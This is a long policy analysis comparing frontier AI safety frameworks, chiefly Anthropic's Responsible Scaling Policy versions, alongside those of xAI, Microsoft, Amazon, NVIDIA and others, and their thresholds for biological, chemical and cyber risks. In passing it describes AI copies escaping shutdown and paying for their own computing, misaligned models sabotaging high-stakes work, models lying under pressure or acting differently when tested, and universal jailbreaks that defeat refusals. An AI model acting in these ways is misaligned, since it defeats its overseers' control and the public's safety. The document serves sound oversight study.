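The original threshold lacked a convincing pathway to harm. A model that can rent a server and copy itself there has not yet hurt anyone. To show how that ability could lead to thousands of deaths, an analyst has to explain how the copies would pay for their computing, avoid shutdown and do damage. Without those steps, there is little basis for choosing a threshold of 50% over 20% or 80%. The town council would have made the same mistake if it had set its limit at 50 successful beginners in 100 before working out how many break-ins would follow.

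A provisional threshold is better than none, because it requires the developer to test for the ability. But Anthropic published its new conclusion without the threat model behind it, so outsiders could not check whether the early levels were harmless. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 critique, adds that version 1 dealt with "containment", which was supposed to cover a model escaping by itself, while version 2 dealt only with security. The critique concedes that the ASL-3 measures had never done much about escape. Version 2.2 requires an argument about models with misaligned goals, but only once a model can do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. Version 3 has neither a threshold nor a checkpoint for replication.

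### Version 2: an affirmative case instead of fixed tests

Version 2.0 separated capability thresholds from safeguards. "AI Safety Level" (ASL) now meant a set of safeguards, and the threshold a model crossed determined which set it needed. This let Anthropic match the safeguards to the danger. For example, under version 2.2, a model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher needed ASL-3 security against theft but not the ASL-3 measures against misuse.

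Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests had caused problems in the policy's first year. Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with tests it thought more accurate, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It had also finished one round of testing three days late and used the extra time to improve the results. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

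In place of fixed tests, Anthropic required itself to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold:

- **Threat model mapping:** Anthropic had to show that it had identified the most likely and most consequential combinations of actor, attack pathway, missing capability and harm. It also had to argue that no threat model it had left out carried a substantial risk.
- **Evaluations:** tests had to provide strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills.
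- **Elicitation:** researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker had to try to draw out the model's abilities, using a version without its usual safety training.
- **Forecasting:** the company had to estimate how much further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, much as OpenAI later did with Astra. In the town example, the tutor's maker would have to convince the council that fewer than 27 beginners in 100 would succeed even with more time or better materials. Anthropic, however, judged its own case, with the decision made by its chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy.

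Threat models could also justify weaker safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that the danger from a model helping with weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Readers can follow this reasoning and see its weak point, which is that a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

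### How a row in version 3 works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that gives each threshold its own row, alongside Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that layout. Its row on known types of chemical and biological weapons is the simplest.

| Part of the row | Content |
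|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| Harm | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic's plan | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, vetting of users who get exemptions, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks |
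| Recommended standard | A "strong argument" that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
| What the argument will probably need | Evidence that the restrictions are hard to get around reliably, and precautions against opportunistic theft |

The row includes an actor, a contribution from the model and an outcome, but almost no pathway. It does not specify which steps in making a weapon currently stop people with basic training, or which of those steps a model would remove.

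The recommended argument has to cover particular actors, so it provides some of what the threshold leaves out. Anthropic describes these actors much more fully in this column than Google DeepMind does in its notes on security.

| Threshold | Who the argument has to cover |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Well-funded, well-staffed groups |
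| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings ("High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0) | The AI systems themselves |
| Automated research in key fields | Teams backed by leading states, Anthropic's own employees up to the chief executive, and the AI systems |

Anthropic does not promise to meet the recommended standards in all circumstances. It expects to meet those for known weapons continuously, but does not guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

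An appendix adds firmer commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If all its rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. It will also make a significant effort to adopt any clearly better safeguard a competitor has introduced, provided the cost is comparable, though not necessarily if that would cause a delay.

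### What a Risk Report must contain

The policy requires Anthropic to explain in a Risk Report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess ("threat model identification"). Anthropic must also describe the relevant threat models, including at least the four in the table ("threat model specification").

For each threat model, Anthropic must present its evidence about the models' abilities and behavior, describe the safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether a model has crossed the threshold and explain why the benefits justify the overall risk. The assessment concerns absolute risk, so Anthropic cannot call a dangerous model safe because a competitor's is just as dangerous, though it can use that comparison to justify going ahead. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which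 must also describe the competition and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

These requirements are weaker than version 2's in one respect, because Anthropic has to give its criteria for choosing threat models but no longer has to argue that it has missed no important ones. It has sometimes done more than this. Its August 2026 report, for example, has a section arguing that its threat modeling for misalignment is sufficient. Outsiders also get more detail than they did under version 2, when they received summaries of the company's internal reports. Anthropic now publishes each Risk Report in full, apart from redactions.

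The redactions matter because outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that an outsider could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but it also reduced internal access to the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to a required minimum of 200 employees.

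### No threshold for cyberattacks

None of the four rows covers cyberattacks. In 2023 Anthropic gave cyber threats as an example of catastrophic misuse and planned to develop threat models for them with experts. The only capability version 2.2 listed under "ongoing assessment" was cyber operations, which it defined as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic did not yet know where a threshold should be, and thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

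Version 3.0 dropped the entry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, notes that the policy does not explain this or the removal of radiological and nuclear risks. It suggests that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. That would fit version 3's higher bar for catastrophe. Anthropic has not confirmed it, and the changelog entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention cyber.

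Anthropic has nevertheless treated its recent models as a serious cyber risk. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work, while security professionals can apply for one of three levels of less restricted access. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy had mentioned tiered access as a possible response, but Anthropic adopted it only after removing cyber capabilities from the policy. Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework may also cover cyber, because California's law includes some cyberattacks. The Responsible Scaling Policy itself sets no level of hacking ability at which Anthropic must act.

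### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic gives two main reasons for version 3. The first is that it found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid" for models that do not exist yet. Its record supports this. In version 1, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, and Williams and Freund observe that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

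The other reason is that one developer cannot make AI safe alone. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, it argues, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had not faced this situation when it rewrote the framework, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and careless, and weaker when a short delay would do little harm or a public pause might persuade governments to act.

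Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences could be so burdensome. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company was struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. Version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with the commitment to make an affirmative case about misalignment for models that crossed it. Supporters can read this as ending a bad incentive, and critics as moving a threshold when a model came close to it. In Anthropic's favor, it had published a sabotage report for the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, although the policy did not require one for a model below the threshold.

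### The case against it

Critics object that a threshold that requires an argument binds a developer less than one that requires listed controls. Suppose the town council requires the tutor's maker to check students' identities and refuse lessons on front-door locks. Anyone can see whether the maker has done so. If the council instead requires a strong argument that burglary will not increase, the result depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would prefer independent bodies to judge the arguments, but for now its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

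A list can also fall short, because the tutor's maker could carry out every listed measure while burglars sign up with false papers. To make a good argument, the maker would have to deal with the false papers. Version 2 already combined the two approaches, since its ASL-3 standard required a "compelling case" that Anthropic had mapped the ways people might misuse the model. The larger loss in version 3 is therefore the obligation to act when the argument fails. Under version 2.2, if even temporary measures could not control the risk, Anthropic would have withdrawn the model or, where the problem was security, deleted its weights. In version 3, the comparable duty to delay applies only in the scenarios that depend on competitors.

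People still dispute how firm the old obligation was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Version 1 limited that exception to an extreme emergency, according to Williams and Freund. Version 2 widened it to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, if the rival's actions posed a serious risk for the world. A commenter discussing Karnofsky's piece on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text made the conditions for a pause very clear, even if Anthropic could later change them. Both accounts can be true, because the old policy had a clear default that Anthropic could abandon, though doing so would have been conspicuous.

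Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more positively. They prefer an honest account of Anthropic's constraints to a promise it would not keep, and they value the Risk Reports, especially for models used only inside the company. They also stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic continues to assess its own work. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for releases above a certain capability level.

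The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals introduced with version 3, shows the value and limits of this approach. One goal was for Anthropic to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal was specific and difficult, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of reaching it. But Anthropic also wrote the goal and, under the goal's terms, assessed the result in its own report.

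Anthropic has also shown that it will delay a model when no binding rule requires it to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on November 30 that the company was postponing a release to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that it had called for federal pauses in AI training. Version 2 probably would not have required this delay either, since it had no cyber threshold. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The decision therefore rests on Anthropic's own judgment, and its policy has no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to check it.

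## The formats of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and others

By December 2025, eight companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published frameworks. Most list capabilities or risk categories, but a few are organized differently. xAI for a time set its limits as test scores, NVIDIA rates a model partly by its intended use, and Cohere focuses on harms that can arise in ordinary business.

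### xAI's benchmark scores

xAI develops the Grok models and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, as Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports. It now trades as SpaceXAI, though SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) use yet another name.

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework built around benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark, the draft gave an example of the highest score xAI might allow and a score that experts or existing models had achieved.

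| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory questions | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%; best model 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge | 65% | GPT-4 82.2% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory instructions | 50% | Human experts 79% |
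| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in altered laboratory instructions | 20% | Average expert 38.4% |
| Cybench | Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | 30% | Best model of 2024, 35% within ten attempts |
| WMDP-Cyber | Multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous hacking knowledge | 50% | GPT-4 55.3% |

Every limit is lower than the scores beside it. A strong model could stay within the limits only if it refused to answer or xAI suppressed the model's knowledge. xAI intended this, because it planned to treat its safeguards as adequate only if the scores stayed within the limits. Two months later, OpenAI abandoned a similar method as flawed.

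The draft also let xAI release a model that exceeded a limit if the benefits outweighed the risk, for example because the model would help defenders more than attackers. xAI probably needed some flexibility of this kind for Cybench, since a model that solves fewer than 30% of its challenges is not much use to a security professional, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 later solved nearly all of them.

When xAI (2025) finalized the framework that August, it kept all the benchmarks in the table except LAB-Bench but dropped their limits. It had two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

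- The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
- The model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

xAI (2025) kept both conditions in the version of December 30, 2025, and repeated its plan to add more. xAI (2026) removed both from the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026, which has no numerical thresholds and names no benchmarks.

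### What a score leaves out

Scores have an advantage over most of the thresholds in other frameworks because no committee has to decide what "severe" or "reasonably hardened" means. A model that lies in 55% of the MASK cases fails. Outsiders can also run a public benchmark themselves, but only one of xAI's two conditions used one, because the biology and chemistry questions were internal.

A score has no built-in connection to a harm. Suppose the town council had limited the lock-picking tutor to 65% on a written exam about locks. A tutor that can recite the parts of every lock might exceed that limit without ever teaching anyone to open one, while a tutor with a poor memory might stay under it and still be an excellent coach. The council derived its original threshold of 27 successful beginners in 100 from a number of break-ins, so it would know to raise that threshold if burglars found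 it harder to sell stolen goods. It would not know how to adjust the 65% limit in response to the same change.

xAI did publish some of the missing pathway. Its August and December 2025 versions describe how an attacker would develop a weapon and list the steps, from planning to laboratory methods, at which its filters block help. Specialists at SecureBio, RAND and other organizations helped identify them. This is more of a pathway than Anthropic includes in its row on known weapons. But xAI did not explain how blocking those steps led to a limit of 1 in 20, or how much risk would remain at that rate.

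The answer depends on which questions get through and how often a user can try. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a restricted question each time, someone who rephrases it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. xAI also tested resistance to jailbreaks, but set no limit for it. One answer could matter a great deal if it solves the problem holding an attacker back, or not at all if the attacker could have looked it up.

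The MASK condition was weaker still. It was xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would have met it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique written about two weeks after the August version, objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This criticism of the threshold seems right. Lying under pressure may be a warning sign, but a model with no aims of its own could do badly on MASK, and one with such aims could do well. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

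#### The current version

xAI now organizes its framework around the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU Code of Practice. It has developed scenarios that set out the causes, potential harms and mitigations of the most significant risks, and it consults risk tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It publishes neither the scenarios nor the tiers. The Code calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so xAI may well have numbers that the public cannot see.

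xAI's cyber section became more informative. In December 2025, the company reported that its models' offensive abilities were still below those of a human professional, and it relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. By June, it considered frontier models good enough to give attackers "meaningful uplift" in several phases of an operation. It said less sophisticated attackers would face fewer barriers and well-resourced ones could work faster. The weapons section became less informative, losing its list of blocked steps.

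xAI published nothing to replace the thresholds it removed, though they were poor and losing them is not a great loss in itself. Park reports that the company launched Grok 4.5 on July 9, nine days after the new framework took effect, without a model card, its name for a system card. It did publish one for the next model, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes several of the old benchmarks, among them the virology test and a revised MASK. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the September model let through 3.3% of risky requests on the company's own cyber test. Without a published limit, readers can compare that figure with other models' results but cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

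### Microsoft's skill levels

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) shares its title with OpenAI's and replaced a version published a year earlier. It tracks five capabilities, three of which (weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy) have thresholds for low, medium, high and critical risk. For weapons and cyberattacks, Microsoft distinguishes the levels largely by how skilled a person would have to be to cause harm with the model's help.

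| Cyber risk level | Who the model helps | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nobody in particular | Gathers public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack |
| Medium | A low-skilled actor | Partly automates tasks such as choosing targets for simple phishing |
| High | A low-to-medium-skilled actor | Meaningful uplift toward "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure" |
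| Critical | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | Meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws for the low-skilled actor; new and effective strategies against hardened targets for the expert |

This compactly includes an actor, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no actor. It also makes the thresholds easier to test, since an assessor knows what kind of volunteer to recruit. But High and Critical overlap. One of Microsoft's examples at High is a model that discovers new chains of exploits, and if it does this for a low-skilled user, it seems to meet the Critical description too. The harm is also clearer at High, where Microsoft specifies disruptive or destructive attacks, than at Critical, where it describes only what the attacker could do.

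Microsoft first screens its most advanced models on general skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, using benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. It then tests only the models that show frontier-level ability for the tracked risks. The screening saves effort on the many small models Microsoft builds, and it should work well as long as dangerous abilities come with general ones. It could miss a model that is excellent at biology and mediocre at everything else. Microsoft intends to screen more directly for the dangerous abilities as tests improve.

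Microsoft's deeper assessment draws on risk models that rank scenarios by severity and likelihood and identify the attackers and technical bottlenecks. It describes this method but doesn't publish the results, so the four-level tables are the only part of the threat models that outsiders see.

Two features of Microsoft's assessment make a low or medium rating harder to interpret. First, Microsoft may consider how much a model adds to tools already available, including models with downloadable weights, so the risk it accepts can rise as those tools improve. Second, it rates each model again after adding safeguards and requires a result of low or medium. For weapons, a model counts as low if it "does not respond" to dangerous questions, so a model with extensive knowledge and reliable refusals could get the same rating as one with none. Microsoft also rates models before adding safeguards,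 so it can still distinguish the two internally. It commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

The other two capabilities, loss of control and harmful manipulation, have no thresholds. Microsoft added them in 2026 in response to the EU Code and new laws in California and New York, and is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept.

### Amazon's three thresholds

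According to METR's December 2025 comparison, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets "Critical Capability Thresholds" in three domains: weapons proliferation, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon defines these thresholds as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", and applies safeguards when a model crosses one.

A sentence on the harm accompanies the capability. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the concern is that a model could "guide malicious actors in developing" them. The word "guide" suggests a pathway in which the model leads a person through a process rather than answering isolated questions. "Malicious actors" is much less specific. It could mean a student working alone or a government laboratory, and a model that is useful to one may add nothing for the other. Microsoft avoids this ambiguity by dividing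 actors by skill, which makes its table longer.

### NVIDIA's risk factors

NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* assigns a model to a risk category based on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it operates. Intended use is the unusual factor. A model that suggests repairs to an engineer is less dangerous than the same model running a power station unsupervised, but a threshold based only on capability would put both in the same category.

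Combining several factors into one rating has a drawback that a hypothetical example can show. An assessor rates each factor from 1 to 5.

| Model | Capability | Use | Autonomy | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant for biologists | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Agent that runs a warehouse | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

The two models get the same risk score if the assessor adds the ratings, but the warehouse agent gets a higher one if the assessor multiplies them, even though the biology assistant is the one that might help someone make a weapon. Neither score shows which harm to guard against, and the two models need entirely different safeguards. A developer can reduce the problem by scoring each harm separately, but it then needs a scenario for each harm to justify the ratings.

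Intended use is also a poor guide to what criminals will do, especially with a model whose weights anyone can download.

NVIDIA's framework covers cyber offense, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta leave discrimination to other policies.

### Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, lists four dangers that it calls threat models: cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication and, potentially, help with biological weapons. It describes its capability levels as illustrative and promises detailed tests before it deploys a frontier coding model. METR notes that Magic, like xAI, relies heavily on benchmark scores.

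G42's initial list contains little more than two categories, but the company describes the biological threat more fully elsewhere in its framework. It specifies someone with only introductory biology experience and also considers specialized biological design tools, which a screening test for general ability could miss.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, divides its framework into loss of control and misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example of misuse. The framework has conditions for halting a release but no capability thresholds.

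Cohere sells models to businesses, and its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Some of these harms can occur without a malicious actor. A bank that uses a model to sort loan applications could unintentionally reject people unlawfully, or a programmer could install flawed code that the model wrote. Cohere has no capability thresholds either, which makes sense for these harms because a weak model may write insecure code more often than a strong one. The approach fits Cohere's customers, but it offers little guidance on what the company would do if a model became able to help with a mass-casualty attack.

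### Chinese frameworks

None of the twelve publishers in METR's comparison is Chinese. The closest Chinese counterpart comes from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory. Version 1.5 of its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), assesses the risks of rapidly advancing AI models. Such an assessment can inform a developer's decisions, but it does not commit a company to holding back its own models. Publishing a framework does not guarantee good practice. xAI has published one, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives it a failing grade, along with the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

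The table compares the eight companies' formats. The last six rows follow METR's December 2025 comparison, and a dash marks a detail missing from that comparison's list of covered threats.

| Company | Organizing unit | Domains | Actor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk domain, with unpublished tiers | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | Broad groups, described most fully for cyber | General, such as serious disruption to infrastructure |
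| Microsoft, February 2026 | Capability, with four risk levels for three of the five | Weapons, cyber, autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Yes, by skill level, for weapons and cyber | Type of weapon or attack, with no figure for scale |
| Amazon | Capability threshold | Weapons, cyber, AI research | "Malicious actors" | Severe risk to public safety |
| NVIDIA | Risk category based on capability, use and autonomy | Cyber, weapons, manipulation, discrimination | – | Large-scale discrimination; otherwise – |
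| Magic | Threat model with an illustrative capability level | Cyber, AI research, replication, biological weapons | Yes, for biological weapons | Yes, for biological weapons |
| G42 | Hazardous capability | Biological weapons, cyber | Yes, for biological weapons | Biological weapons, including more damaging new ones |
| Naver | Broad risk category | Loss of control, misuse | – | Biochemical weapons, as an example |
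| Cohere | Type of misuse or harmful output | Malware, child exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | – | Yes, such as illegal discrimination |

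## One harm compared across frameworks: chemical and biological weapons

In 2025, developers' thresholds for biological weapons looked very similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) compared six member companies in May and reported an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", which treats a model as dangerous when it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or use biological weapons than the other resources available to them would.

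The current thresholds share that core but differ in almost every detail. The table gives their wording in Anthropic's version 3.4, Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI repeats its High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as Tiers 2 and 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework.

| Threshold | Actor's skill and resources | Kind of help | Baseline | Known or novel agent | Scale of harm |
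|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | None stated | Known | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to use | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
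| OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Novice with basic relevant training | Meaningful help that enables the novice to create a threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Known | More frequent terrorist attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop a threat, or completes the work itself | None stated | Novel; also known, regulated agents if the model works alone | Could kill millions |
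| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resources | Uplift in unpublished "reference scenarios" | A world without generative AI | Not stated | Severe |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Low to medium resources | Uplift in the same kind of scenarios | A world without generative AI | Not stated | Significant but not severe |
| Meta, CB 1 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Enough ability for complex scientific work, or to make a weak attack worse | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Known | "Medium-impact" |
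| Meta, CB 2 | Well-resourced, highly skilled group | Production of a high-impact agent, or raising a weaker one to that level | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Known or equivalent | "High-impact" |
| Meta, CB 3 | Highly skilled group with extensive resources | Meaningfully faster development | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Novel, biological only | "High-impact" |

### Who gets the help

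OpenAI describes the actor by training, Google DeepMind by resources, and Meta by both. Anthropic uses training for known weapons and both for novel ones. These choices affect which models count as dangerous. For example, a model that raised the success rate of poorly funded PhD biologists on a difficult laboratory task from 40% to 70%, but did nothing for beginners, could reach Google DeepMind's level because the biologists have few resources. It would not reach OpenAI's High threshold or Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, because the biologists are not beginners.

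Among the four developers, only Meta clearly covers well-funded experts who want to produce a known agent. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, and OpenAI's threshold for helping experts concerns novel threats. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's medium level in 2025 also included some assistance to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat.

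One reason to concentrate on beginners is that there are far more of them and they have more to gain from a patient adviser. But a proportionally smaller improvement for experts can do as much damage. If 1,000 beginners try and a model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, two more succeed, the same increase as when 20 expert groups try and a model raises their chance from 20% to 30%.

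### How much help, and with what

OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the model enable someone to create a threat. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also includes using the weapon. The Forum's summary says "obtain, produce, or deploy", so help with any one of these could be enough. Anthropic's earlier threshold also had "or", but since version 3.0 the wording has been "create/obtain and deploy". Read literally, that excludes a model that helps only with production. Anthropic may not intend to exclude such a model, because its help would still make someone who can already manage the other steps more likely to complete an attack.

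The frameworks are even less clear about how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. Developers call it "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that each company has to decide for itself what these words mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them, which in a country with a million science graduates would be 100 people or all one million.

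OpenAI's tiers make this a little more specific. A Tier 2 model gives detailed and accurate information, much as a specialist would in conversation, and helps the user solve problems successfully. Tier 1 is surprisingly broad, since its examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The tiers seem to differ in whether a beginner could succeed with the help or only an expert could use it.

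According to the same critique, misuse is a fairly low-stakes problem for models that run on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for chemical weapons than for contagious diseases, where the first successful attack could also be the largest.

### Three baselines

OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the world with the model to a world without generative AI. Meta's "net new" test excludes any outcome that people could already cause at the same scale and cost without general-purpose AI.

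Meta uses that test only to choose which outcomes belong in its framework. In its uplift studies, Meta can give the control group existing AI models, so it has two baselines, which can lead to very different conclusions.

In the invented example below, 30 out of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using a new model, and each developer treats a gain of 20 more beginners as significant.

| Comparison group | Where the baseline comes from | Succeed without the new model | Gain | Threshold met? |
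|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI | 4 | 26 | Yes |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | Google DeepMind; Meta's "net new" test | 12 | 18 | No |
| Today's tools, including rival AI models | Meta's definition of an uplift study | 26 | 4 | No |

The model is the same in every row. OpenAI's baseline gives the largest gain partly because it is fixed at 2021, so 8 of the 26 points come from other resources that have improved since then. This errs on the side of caution, but AI accounts for a shrinking share of the measured gain over time. Google DeepMind's baseline avoids this problem, though it becomes harder to test as generative AI spreads into search engines and other ordinary tools.

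Anthropic used to make a much more specific comparison. The version of its threshold that the Forum reprinted in May 2025 compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed attackers had funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialized expertise. Anthropic's current threshold for known weapons has no baseline. Its threshold for novel weapons has one, but Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 only as an example of that baseline.

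### Known and novel agents

Novel weapons usually get a separate, higher threshold because society may have no defense ready. OpenAI gives this reason for its estimate of millions of deaths. Its Critical threshold also covers a model that can do all the work on a known, regulated biological agent without human help.

Google DeepMind applies a single threshold to known and novel agents. It covers only actors with low to medium resources, so a well-resourced group designing a new agent appears to fall outside it. The name "uplift level 1" allows for a second level, but version 3.1 does not have one.

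OpenAI groups chemical and biological weapons together but prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats can be more severe. It uses those tests as indicators for the whole category, so a model unusually strong in chemistry could be rated too low.

Developers also plan different responses to novel threats. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt development and contribute to pandemic preparedness. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. It would also identify the most worrying pathways and recommend ways for policymakers to detect and respond to them early.

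Scale is the least precise part of most of these thresholds. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 and OpenAI's "millions of deaths" give at least a rough idea of it. Meta does not define "medium-impact" or "high-impact", and "medium-impact" is a little odd in its CB 1 entry, since an outcome has to be catastrophic to be on the list. OpenAI's High threshold has the same wording in both of its frameworks, although the frameworks set very different minimum levels of harm.

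### How the wording changed

The threshold in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was a model that could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" and substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Version 3.1 extends the threshold to actors with medium resources and replaces the mass casualty event with additional expected harm on a severe scale, which is harder to picture and test.

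Meta kept its outcomes largely the same but revised the scenarios under them. Version 2 drops a 2025 scenario in which small cells of low- and moderate-skill actors "consistently" carried out complex laboratory work. The Forum had praised this kind of wording because it covers practical feasibility as well as knowledge.

Anthropic made the largest changes, all to its higher threshold.

| | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
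|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |
| Model's contribution | Substantial uplift, such as designing novel weapons or greatly reducing technical barriers | Significant help to make or obtain weapons and use them | Replaces the missing specialist throughout the process |
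| Scale of harm | None stated | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The 2025 threshold also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic dropped those in version 3.0 and no longer limited the threshold to states. But it set the minimum harm so high that a weapon causing another disaster on the scale of COVID-19 would not have met it.

#### Did the May 2026 revision raise the bar?

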